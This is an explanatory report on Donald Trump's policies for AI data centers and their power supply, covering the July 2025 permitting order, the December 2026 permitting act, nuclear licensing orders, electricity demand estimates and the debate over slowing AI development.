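# Donald Trump's orders, laws and summits on AI data centers and energy

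## Why Trump treats data centers and electricity as AI policy

Since returning to office in January 2025, US President Donald Trump has made building data centers, and the power plants and grid connections that supply them, a central part of federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The measures have included executive orders, emergency powers, summits, a voluntary pledge by technology companies and, on December 3, 2026, an act of Congress. They differ considerably in legal force, but the reasoning behind them is much the same. It holds that leadership in AI depends on computing power, which depends on electricity, so a government that wants to lead should make it easier to build data centers and the infrastructure that powers them.

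### Data centers and their demand for power

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of networked computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. In an AI data center, most of those computers hold specialized chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Developers call this computing power "compute". To train a model, they run thousands of chips together for weeks or months. The chips adjust billions of numerical settings, a little at a time, until the model predicts its training data well. Running the finished model also takes compute, because the chips must calculate with those settings again for each fragment of an answer. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so the data center uses more electricity for cooling.

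The International Energy Agency estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that by 2027 a single rack of AI servers, the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. The energy needed for any one AI task has dropped at least tenfold a year, and a simple text query now typically uses less electricity than running a television for the same length of time. But people increasingly ask for video, long chains of reasoning, and agents that work through a job on their own, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query.

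Watts measure how fast a site uses electricity, and watt-hours measure the total it has used. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. A site that draws 100 MW continuously for a year (8,760 hours) uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, or 0.876 terawatt-hours (TWh). The average US home uses between 10,000 and 11,000 kilowatt-hours a year in the Energy Information Administration's recent counts, so the site uses the same amount of electricity as 80,000 to 88,000 homes. Actual sites tend to use less than their connection allows, because operators add servers gradually and often ask for a bigger connection than they need at first.

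Data centers worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and AI-focused ones used 50% more. The IEA expected the total to reach 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reported that the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 put the 2030 figure at about 1,000 TWh and projected that data centers' carbon dioxide emissions would rise by 70%.

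The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of national consumption. PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in ‘new era’ for energy, says IEA* reports that the IEA expects US electricity demand to grow by around 2% a year through 2030, with data centers supplying about half of the growth. The country generates a little over 4,000 TWh a year, so 2% growth would add about 80 TWh annually. Data centers would account for about 40 TWh of that, enough to run about 45 more sites like the one in the example each year.

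Developers' plans far exceed these projections. Fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 GW, roughly the peak demand of the United Kingdom, according to a summary of the November outlook on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网), *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). If those projects drew that much power nonstop, they would use 438 TWh a year, nearly as much as all the world's data centers used in 2025. The IEA warns that not all planned projects will be completed.

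### Who decides what

Local, state and federal authorities share control over the approvals and power supply that data centers need in the United States. Cities and counties control zoning. States regulate the utilities that sell power to homes and businesses, including their rates, and decide where most power plants and power lines may go. Federal agencies get involved when a project needs federal land, money or permits. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) then requires them to study the environmental effects of a major action before deciding on it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. It also supervises the regional grid operators that run the transmission grid and the power market in much of the country. The largest, PJM, covers all or part of 13 states from Virginia to Illinois.

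A president can therefore speed up a federal permit but cannot make a county rezone land. *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, 2026) reports that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, signed a law in May 2026 that he said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs on to households, and that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year ban in July on building large data centers. Zoning remains local under the December 2026 law, but *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) reports that the law widens federal power to site and approve certain large transmission lines.

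### Timeline

- January 20, 2025: Trump declares a national energy emergency.
- January 23, 2025: Trump orders officials to write an AI action plan.
- May 23, 2025: Trump signs four orders to speed up nuclear power.
- July 15, 2025: At a summit in Pittsburgh, Trump announces more than $92 billion of company investments in Pennsylvania.
- July 23, 2025: Trump releases the AI Action Plan and signs three orders, among them Executive Order 14318, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025).
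- October 23, 2025: Energy Secretary Chris Wright asks FERC for rules on connecting large loads, meaning single customers of more than 20 MW.
- December 18, 2025: FERC tells PJM to write rules for co-location, the placing of a data center beside a power plant that supplies it directly.
- January 2026: The administration and the governors of PJM's 13 states agree on a statement of principles for new power supply.
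- March 4, 2026: Technology companies join the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise to pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centers need.
- July 23, 2026: Governors, utilities and data center developers join the pledge.
- December 3, 2026: Trump signs the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (the 2026 permitting act), S. 5653 in the Senate and H.R. 2347 in the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

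### Trump's argument

Trump's argument starts with competition with China. At the Pittsburgh summit, he said that China had added 11 times as much generating capacity as the United States in Joe Biden's last year as president, and promised that America would now do more than China (The Washington Times, 2025). Axios' *Trump pledges more power to match AI investments in Pennsylvania* (2025) reports that he also said the United States was already winning the AI race and that the new investments were crucial to staying ahead. In September 2026, he told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

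From there Trump goes straight to electricity. "Remaining the world's leader in AI will require an enormous increase in energy production", he said in Pittsburgh, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Trump Announces Pennsylvania Will Receive $90B+ in AI and Energy Investments*. His argument depends on the assumption that the side with more compute will lead, which he doesn't state in these remarks. He draws the conclusion about government in the July 2025 order, where he made it a priority to speed construction by "easing Federal regulatory burdens". The Lexington Institute, a Virginia think tank, quotes that line in *On AI, “We’re Leading China By A Lot” Says Trump*.

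In a speech on July 23, 2025, Trump told an audience of technology executives that they needed electricity equal to "double what we produce right now for everything", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Donald Trump Delivers an AI Policy Speech and Signs Executive Orders* (2025). He attributed the claim to the industry, with some astonishment. He was right that demand will rise, but the increase he described is far larger than forecasts suggest, at least for this decade. Doubling US output would mean about another 4,000 TWh a year, roughly four times what the IEA expects all the world's data centers to use in 2030. Growth of 2% a year adds only about 10% in five years.

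Trump makes a more commercial case to towns that might host a data center. At the July 2026 pledge event, he said that such places would be "rich" and that "If you don't take all that money, somebody else is going to take it." This is his argument about China on a smaller scale, that whoever refuses to build loses out to someone who will, and so achieves nothing by refusing.

At the Pittsburgh summit, Wright spoke of an "AI arms race" and said that winning it would take "massively more energy." He also tied new power plants to the return of manufacturing. *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that White House officials presented the 2026 permitting act as an answer to the cost of living, and that the administration claims it will unlock $1.5 trillion in energy investment. At the signing, Trump himself promised the largest boom in US infrastructure investment since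 the interstate highways.

### Does more power win the race?

China generated nearly 8,000 TWh of electricity in 2024, about twice as much as the United States, according to the Lexington Institute. Trump says that America still leads China in AI "by a lot", which could not be true if electricity alone decided who was ahead. The argument for treating electricity as AI policy must therefore be the weaker one that power is a limit on AI, and the first limit that American companies, which have the best chips, run into. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, holds roughly this view and told the Associated Press that America's weakness is a lack of power generation. Huang has a commercial interest in the matter, since customers with more power buy more of Nvidia's chips. But grid connections are slow enough that US developers have begun building gas plants on their own sites, even though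 the IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas power takes 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center's demand.

Power is only one of several bottlenecks. The IEA also lists chips, capital, gas turbines and the fast memory that AI chips need. It expects the memory shortage to last through at least the end of 2027, and permit reform won't fix it. Still, the IEA advises governments to speed up permitting and better manage the queues for grid connections, which is close to the last step of Trump's argument. It also advises them to make data centers use power flexibly and to allocate the costs of new supply fairly.

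Critics of Trump's energy policy accept his goal but say he is working against it. *Losing the AI Race*, by the clean-energy advocacy group Climate Power, argued that Trump's orders and signature law had stopped wind, solar and battery projects while demand surged. The group is a political opponent, but it is hard to dispute that blocking some sources of electricity is a setback if winning the race depends on having more of it. The administration answers that those sources were the mistake. Wright called earlier policy an "energy crazy train", and Trump backs coal, gas and nuclear plants. But gas plants need turbines, and manufacturers cannot keep up after orders jumped by 70% in 2025. The 2026 permitting act protects permits that agencies have already issued, as the renewables industry wanted, but Geman reported that large environmental groups expect the administration to keep obstructing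 wind and solar.

Having the most computing power may not be enough for a country to gain the most from AI. The IEA distinguishes the race to develop more powerful models from the race to apply AI across the economy, and finds that China is particularly focused on applying it. A country could lead in developing models and still gain less from AI than a rival whose factories use ordinary models well. A company that gets ten times as much work from each kilowatt-hour also gains computing power without a new power plant.

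Defenders of rapid construction can fairly answer both points. Applying AI widely also requires data centers, because the models must run at enormous scale. And demand has so far risen alongside efficiency. The electricity use of AI-focused data centers rose by half in a year when AI was becoming far more efficient at each task. Compute therefore matters a great deal, but it doesn't decide the contest alone, so a policy judged only by gigawatts will miss other things that affect the outcome.

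### Should the race go this fast?

Other critics object to the speed of AI development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said his company and its rivals must slow down, and asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, Stanciuc reported. Their companies build most of the models with which the United States is racing China. OpenAI's chief scientist had said that no lab had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, well enough to keep scaling at full speed.

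Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legislation for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want one. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law, would halt advanced AI development.

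Trump answered the September call within two days. He said guardrails were possible, but that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day he wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that large companies are asking for rules that smaller rivals, unlike them, cannot afford to follow.

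Sacks's charge is about motive, and it might be correct even if the risks are real. Trump gave no reasons in those remarks for predicting that the dangers will not materialize, and his prediction contradicts what senior researchers at the labs say about their own systems. The appeal to China is more serious, because a country that slows down alone may be overtaken. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged global cooperation unlikely before a major incident. But the harm from a delay depends on the size of the American lead, and Trump's confidence in that lead weakens the case against waiting, because a country that is far ahead can wait 60 to 90 days and stay ahead.

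Amodei's proposals concern how companies train and use models, so a government could adopt them and keep approving data centers at the present rate. Pausing construction would cost the economy more. Data centers have been among the main drivers of US economic growth, and a site takes far longer to build than a safety test takes to run, so a year's halt could leave a capacity shortage long after construction resumed.

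## Permits: the July 2025 data center order and the December 2026 law

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order meant to speed up data center permits, and in December 2026 he signed a law that goes much further. An executive order directs agencies to use powers that Congress has already given them, and a later president can revoke it. The 2026 permitting act changes the statutes, including the rules on what courts may do about a flawed environmental review. But both deal mainly with federal approvals, and a data center on private land may need very few of them.

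### Which projects the order covers

Executive Order 14318 applies to any facility that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI training, inference (running a finished model), simulation or synthetic data generation. An ordinary cloud data center of the same size does not qualify. The order also covers the infrastructure and equipment that AI data centers depend on, such as power lines, gas pipelines, turbines, chips and storage hardware, and the factories that make them.

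A project in either group becomes a Qualifying Project if it passes any one of four tests:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million;
- it adds more than 100 MW of load;
- it protects national security; or
- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

Any data center that fits the definition already meets the 100 MW test, so the other tests matter mainly for suppliers, such as a chip factory or a gas plant. The order sets no criteria for designation, so the secretaries choose what to designate.

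The eligible power equipment includes gas turbines, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment, and "any other dispatchable baseload energy sources". Operators can turn a dispatchable source up or down when they choose, and a baseload source runs steadily around the clock. Wind and solar farms are neither, because their output depends on the weather. The order doesn't prohibit them, and a data center that runs on solar power can still qualify, but the solar farm itself has no clear claim to the faster permits and financial support that a gas plant would get. The list of components is not exhaustive, so a secretary could try to include a solar farm but doesn't have to.

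### What the order tells agencies to do

Much of the order concerns NEPA reviews. Before a federal agency grants a permit, a lease or a loan, it checks whether the action falls under a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that normally do no significant harm. If none applies, the agency usually writes an environmental assessment, and if the effects look significant, it must write a full environmental impact statement. R Street Institute's *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026) cites the free-market think tank's earlier finding that projects needing a full statement took 4.5 years on average to complete the process, and that a quarter of the statements took more than six years. Congress set a two-year deadline in 2023, so newer reviews should be quicker.

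Trump gave agencies ten days to list existing exclusions that could help Qualifying Projects, and told them to work on new ones with the White House's Council on Environmental Quality. The order also directs the Commerce Department to launch a program of financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements (promises to buy what a plant produces). By statute, such aid isn't a federal action that triggers NEPA if the agency lacks enough control over how the recipient uses it. Trump told agencies to presume they lack that control whenever federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost. A $4 billion data center could then take a $1.9 billion federal loan without a NEPA review of the loan. The 50% threshold isn't in the statute, so courts need not accept it. The money for the program depends on Congress.

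Projects that still need review can enter FAST-41, the federal program that coordinates permits for large projects. The program's director can list a project as a "transparency project", which puts its timetable on a public dashboard. The director can later make it a "covered project", for which agencies coordinate their schedules. This helps developers who need several federal permits.

In the order, Trump also directed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to change rules on air, water, toxic substances and waste sites to speed up permits, and to find contaminated sites that data centers could reuse. Once the Interior and Energy departments identify sites, wildlife officials are to assess the next ten years of common construction activities together, which should shorten the study of each project. The Army had 180 days to decide whether data centers need their own nationwide permit,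 a standing approval for work that fills small areas of wetland or stream. The Interior and Energy departments must offer sites on federal land, and the Defense Department may lease land on military bases by competitive bidding.

### The conditions Trump dropped

The order revoked Biden's Executive Order 14141, which had also offered federal land for AI data centers. Biden had signed that order on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. He told the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each. The leases required developers to bring enough new clean power to match their data centers' needs, and nuclear plants and fossil plants with carbon capture counted as clean. Developers also had to meet security standards and work with the government's AI Safety Institute on evaluating the national security risks of models developed there.

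Trump's order has none of these conditions. It treats national security as a reason to favor a project and as a limit on aid and military leases, but it sets no requirements for the models that a data center will train. The government has more leverage here as a landlord than as a regulator, because it can refuse a lease to a company that won't accept testing. But that leverage was modest, since a developer who disliked the terms could build on private land. No company had built a data center under Biden's order when Trump revoked it.

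### What agencies have done

The day after Trump signed the order, the Energy Department selected four of its sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In October 2025 the Air Force offered about 3,100 acres on five bases. The Interior Department approved a data center in Nevada, the first on federal land, but its appeals board stayed the approval, according to Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada*. Officials had relied on a review written for a solar plant, and the board found that environmental groups were likely to show that this violated NEPA.

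The Army Corps of Engineers renewed its nationwide permits in January 2026. One of them covers commercial developments, now explicitly including data centers, if a project destroys no more than half an acre of protected wetland or stream. The EPA announced in September 2025 that developers could start building the non-emitting parts of a plant before getting an air permit. In summer 2026, the agency exempted "islanded" power sources, such as gas plants that supply a data center without feeding the grid, from rules on certain pollutants that cause acid rain, as Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026) reported in *Data Center Opponents Won’t Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*. Gas contains little sulfur, so for a gas plant the exemption mainly removes paperwork and monitoring.

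### What the 2026 permitting act changes

NEPA was already weaker when Congress took up the act. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a planned oil railway, the Supreme Court held that the agency did not have to study the drilling and refining at either end of the line. It also told courts to give agencies substantial deference on what a review covers and how thoroughly. Farber (2026), in *What's Left of NEPA?*, found it remarkable that weakening the law further was still a top priority for reformers.

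The act reduces the number of reviews. As introduced, the bill lengthened the list of actions that don't trigger NEPA, let agencies combine exclusions to cover one project, and let them accept an equivalent state or tribal review in place of their own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). It also set deadlines. If an agency missed one, its head could not travel more than 25 miles on official business until the agency finished the project's review and permits. Agencies have until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their procedures.

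The limits on lawsuits took effect at once. According to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), opponents now have 150 days to sue over a NEPA review, where they once had up to six years. They must allege direct harm, and they can sue only over issues they raised during the public comment period. If a court finds the review deficient, it can return it to the agency for correction, but the project's approval stays in force and construction can continue. A court can no longer halt work with a preliminary injunction on NEPA grounds alone.

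The act also protects permits that agencies have already issued. Bookbinder's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a critical legal memo on the October bill, concluded that the government could never make a project's federal permits stricter, even if circumstances changed. The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), a supporter's guide, presents the protection as a remedy for political abuse of permitting. Renewables developers wanted the protection, but it also covers pipelines, mines and data centers on public land. Trump's agencies will issue the permits until January 2029, so if they approve many gas projects and few wind farms, the next president will have little power to correct the imbalance.

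### Do lawsuits cause the delay?

Supporters of the act have evidence that lawsuits delay energy projects. Joule Post cites a July 2025 study by Resources for the Future, a research institute, of solar and wind projects that went through full impact statements. Opponents sued over nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects. The challenged projects took 53 months to start operating, and the others took 38. The Breakthrough Institute, which favors faster building, examined 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71% of the challenges to energy projects, but the cases delayed those projects by 3.9 years on average.

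These figures probably overstate what the act will save. Opponents tend to sue over large and contentious projects, which might have been slow anyway, and cases that reach an appeals court are among the longest. Neither finding is about data centers. Still, a lawsuit that lasts almost four years does a developer serious harm even if the court rules that the review was lawful all along, and the 150-day limit at least lets developers know their risk of a lawsuit early.

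The limit on remedies is harder to defend. Agencies lost more than a quarter of those energy cases. Under the act, even a project with an unlawful review can go ahead while the agency corrects it, so the developer may finish building before the correction is complete. Bookbinder argues that agencies will therefore put minimal effort into reviews, since poor work won't put the project at risk. Sankar (2026), in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, argues that the law will be virtually impossible to enforce, especially against officials who act in bad faith.

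Bookbinder also concedes that 150 days is enough time to decide whether to sue, and that courts had already become reluctant to cancel permits over poor reviews, because agencies usually reach the same decision again. If courts rarely stopped projects over NEPA, the change matters less than opponents fear or developers hope.

### How the act passed

Republican senators Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee wrote the bill with Democrats Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse, and introduced it on September 30, 2026. The Senate passed it 62–33 on November 19. The House passed it 249–176 on December 1, with votes from 202 Republicans, 46 Democrats and one independent, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). Most Democrats in both chambers voted no. Their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, supported the bill, while their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries,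 opposed it. Some argued that Democrats should have waited until the new year, when they will control both chambers and could negotiate a better deal.

The oil and gas industry, renewable energy developers and labor unions backed the bill. Jason Grumet, who heads the American Clean Power Association, said that a major project that now takes six to eight years to permit could take two or three. Seventeen Democratic state attorneys general opposed the bill, as did many environmental and tribal groups. The Sierra Club supported the renewable energy provisions but said the law "strips power away from communities and Tribes". The environmental law group Earthjustice, in its *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), praised the changes to the grid but objected to making permits irreversible.

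The White House projects $1.5 trillion in new energy investment, based on a similar hope. Jarrod Agen, who directs Trump's National Energy Dominance Council, described it as investment "lingering in the bureaucracy of government", according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). But some of the waiting projects would have received permits without the law, and others will fail for lack of customers, turbines or money, so the total value of waiting projects is a poor measure of what the law adds. The White House's economists also estimated that the law could add up to half a percentage point to annual growth. The Associated Press noted that growth from other policies had not matched estimates.

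### A 300 MW data center on private land

Suppose a developer plans a 300 MW AI data center on private farmland, with its own gas plant and no grid connection. The plant would need 390 to 510 MW of turbines to have the spare capacity that the IEA considers necessary for reliable on-site supply. The data center meets the order's 100 MW test. The table lists the main approvals the project might need.

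| Approval | When the project needs it | Who decides | Effect of the order and the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | Almost always | County or city | None |
| Air permit for construction | Almost certainly, for a gas plant this large | Usually the state, under federal law | The EPA lets some building start earlier; NEPA does not apply to Clean Air Act permits |
| Acid rain permit | No longer, if the plant is islanded | EPA or the state | The 2026 guidance removes it |
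| Wetland permit | If construction fills protected wetlands or streams | Army Corps of Engineers | A nationwide permit covers small losses; the act doubles such permits' terms to ten years |
| Endangered species review | If a federal permit may affect a listed species | Federal wildlife agencies | The act shortens the timetable and links it to NEPA's |
| New gas pipeline | If no existing line can supply the plant | FERC for interstate lines, usually the state for others | The act limits NEPA lawsuits and gives states nine months to rule on water quality for specified gas projects |

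A developer building on dry land beside a gas line with spare capacity might need no NEPA review. The permitting act would then save little or no time, and the order would help mainly through the EPA's changes to air rules. The developer would still need the county's approval and would have to find turbines, which are scarce.

If the site contains several acres of protected wetland or needs a new interstate pipeline, the Corps or FERC would have to conduct a NEPA review. Opponents could sue, but the act would let construction continue during the lawsuit. A lease on federal land would also require a review. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump signs Mike Lee’s bill that could make it harder to stop* (2026) reports that the law could speed up data centers in Utah and make them harder for residents to fight. But Liu and colleagues report that the vast majority of data center projects are on private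 land. Federal review delays most of these projects indirectly, by slowing the pipelines and power lines they rely on.

The permitting bill helps data centers, mostly by speeding up the infrastructure around them, and requires large ones to pay for the grid upgrades they cause. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) found that some people on both sides of the debate exaggerated. Some opponents described the bill as being about data centers, while some supporters said it wouldn't help data centers at all.

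### Local and state opposition

The evidence that local opposition delays data centers is much more direct. In the first half of 2026, it blocked or delayed at least 106 projects with about $198 billion in planned investment, according to Data Center Watch, a monitor run by the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs. The total is a rough measure of lost construction, because it combines cancellations with delays and some of the projects might not have gone ahead anyway. But NEPA review of federal sites cannot explain many of these cases, because the Nevada project was the first data center approved on federal land.

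In the November 2026 elections, voters passed more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict data centers, including at least 17 total bans. Newly elected Democratic governors in at least nine states had campaigned on pausing development or adding restrictions, such as renewable energy requirements. New York had already imposed its one-year ban on large projects. The act limits states' power to object over water quality and to delay certain interstate power lines, but leaves them many other ways to stop a data center. A Sierra Club lawyer fighting gas plants for Meta's Louisiana data center told Liu and colleagues that the case relies heavily on state law and that the act won't slow such campaigns.

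Public opinion gives local officials a reason to use these powers. About three in five Americans told the Pew Research Center in September 2026 that they wouldn't want a new data center in their community. In Heatmap's polling, 71% said they would oppose one near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. People worry about electricity bills, noise, heat, water and pollution. The pollution concern has some basis. The research firm BloombergNEF calculated that completing all the gas plants now planned for data center sites would raise emissions from US power generation about 10% above 2025 levels.

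Faster federal approval could make this opposition worse, because residents who lose the chance to object in a federal review still vote for the officials who control zoning. Some developers have begun to adjust. Amazon has stopped using non-disclosure agreements for pending projects. These agreements had given the projects a reputation for secrecy. Jacob Hochard, an economist at the University of Wyoming, expects companies to offer towns more visible benefits, such as paved roads, a new school or hospital improvements.

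## Power supply: nuclear orders, emergency powers and grid connections

Trump has tried to supply data centers with electricity by licensing reactors faster, stopping old power plants from closing, and pressing regulators to connect large customers sooner. An emergency order to keep a coal plant running can take effect within days. Better connection rules could help within a few years, but most of the reactors Trump wants would not generate power until the 2030s.

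### What the nuclear orders require

Trump signed four orders on nuclear power on May 23, 2025. The most far-reaching, Executive Order 14300, concerns the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors. In the order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Trump pointed out that 133 of the reactors the country authorized between 1954 and 1978 were completed, but only two of those authorized since then had entered commercial operation. He blamed the NRC for charging hourly fees, which he said rewarded slow reviews, and for being too cautious about remote risks.

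The order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and one year to decide whether an existing reactor can keep running. Caps on hourly fees enforce these deadlines, so the agency cannot earn more by taking longer. The order also sets a goal of expanding US nuclear capacity from about 100 GW in 2024 to 400 GW by 2050. Reaching that goal would require adding 12.5 GW, or about a dozen large reactors, every year from 2026, even if no existing plant closed.

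The White House's Executive Order 14302, *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base* (2025), tells the Energy Department to work with industry so that by 2030 ten large reactors are under construction and uprates, which increase the output of existing reactors, provide 5 GW.

Executive Order 14299, the White House's *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), has the most direct connection to AI. It directs the energy secretary to start designating AI data centers at Energy Department sites as critical defense facilities, where appropriate. The power plants and lines that serve them would count as defense infrastructure, which the secretary can protect with emergency measures if the president declares a grid security emergency. The order also directs the department to approve privately funded reactors on its land to power AI, and to set aside at least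 20 metric tons of uranium fuel for them, enriched to between 5% and 20%. Many advanced designs need this fuel, and few suppliers make it. The Army must start up a reactor at a domestic base. The department and the Army would regulate these reactors instead of the NRC.

The fourth order, 14301, created a pilot program for test reactors. The table shows the main targets in all four orders and their status as of early December 2026.

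| Target | Date | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Three test reactors reach criticality | July 4, 2026 | Four did, but only one was outside a national laboratory |
| NRC completes its new rules | November 23, 2026 | Missed; some rules are final, and others will follow in 2027 |
| First advanced reactor running at an Energy Department site chosen for the program | November 23, 2027 | The department has chosen four sites for data centers |
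| Army reactor running at a US base | September 30, 2028 | Not yet due |
| Ten large reactors under construction; 5 GW of uprates | 2030 | The administration plans $17.5 billion in loans for the reactors |
| 400 GW of nuclear capacity | 2050 | About 100 GW when Trump set the target |

### The July 4 deadline

A reactor reaches criticality when its chain reaction sustains itself, with each fission causing one more on average. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 reached criticality on June 4, 2026, Valar Atomics' Ward 250 on June 18 and Deployable Energy's Unity on June 30. Aalo Atomics, which had broken ground only eight months earlier, followed with its Aalo-X early on July 4. The Department of Energy (2026) then announced that it had exceeded the president's goal.

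The department met the goal's number and date but not quite the order's wording. The White House's *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025) called for at least three reactors in a pilot program "outside the National Laboratories". Three of the four were at Idaho National Laboratory, and Unity belonged to a separate department program. The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear developers race for Trump goal of 'criticality' before July 4 deadline* reported that only Ward 250, in Utah, was outside a national laboratory. Oklo's test reactor in Lockhart, Texas, became the second reactor outside a national laboratory in August, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026).

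The July 4 reactors also ran at zero power, meaning they produced too little heat to generate electricity. Engineers can use such a test to confirm their calculations of the core's behavior, but they learn little from it about how the fuel and cooling system will hold up over years at full power or what the electricity will cost. Antares expects to produce electricity in 2027 and supply military bases in 2028.

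### What the NRC has licensed

The NRC issued three construction permits for advanced reactors in 2026. The first went to TerraPower's plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming. In September the agency approved a 300 MW reactor that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, plans at Clinch River. The review took 14 months, four fewer than scheduled, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). The third permit, in November, was for four small reactors at Long Mott in Texas. Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026) reported that the NRC also met its 18-month schedule for that review.

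These reviews were much faster than the several years approvals used to take. But Trump's 18-month limit applies to a decision on building and operating a reactor, and both companies still need a separate operating license. The plants also won't do much for data centers soon, because Long Mott will mainly make steam for a Dow chemical plant and Clinch River will serve general demand in its region.

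Large reactors face a bigger financing problem. The administration plans to lend $17.5 billion to support ten of them, according to a video accompanying *Nuclear developers hit Trump's July 4 deadline* (Patteson, 2026). The last two large reactors completed in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, together cost about $35 billion. Unless the new ones are far cheaper, private investors and utility customers will have to provide most of the money.

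The NRC is also behind on its rules. It was due to propose them by February 23, 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that supports advanced reactors. The agency published its main licensing proposal, which is 553 pages long, around the start of July (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). One of the rules it has finished shortens disputes over license applications by starting hearings while NRC staff are still reviewing an application. Most hearings should end in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

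Congress had asked for faster hearings in 2024, before Trump returned to office, so his orders don't deserve all the credit. The orders also leave some work for Congress. Finan (2026) pointed out in *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* that the 2026 permitting act does not fix problems with the NRC's own procedures and staffing. A House committee unanimously approved six bills on these issues in September 2026.

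### Is the NRC still independent?

Until 1974 a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it up because the two jobs conflicted. Critics fear that Trump is combining them again. Order 14300 makes facilitating nuclear power part of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's mission and requires the agency to work with the White House budget office on its rules. Trump also dismissed one of the agency's commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

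The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, concluded in September 2026 that the orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC. NRC chairman Ho Nieh rejected this, according to Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*. Nieh said that the NRC follows general administration policy, like other agencies, but makes its own regulatory decisions and will take longer than 18 months if safety requires it. His reply mostly concerns individual licenses, so it could be correct without answering the think tank's objection, which was that the White House must approve changes to the rules by which the NRC judges those licenses.

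The NRC bases its radiation limits on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, however small. In 2006 the US National Academies estimated that 100 millisieverts adds about one percentage point to a person's lifetime risk of cancer, so under the model one millisievert adds about a hundredth of a point. Trump called the model unscientific and told the NRC to reconsider it. The Academies had found it consistent with the evidence, but effects at very low doses are too small to measure reliably, so regulators have to decide how cautious to be. An independent regulator might also relax the limits, but the public would have less reason to suspect that the president had chosen the answer in advance.

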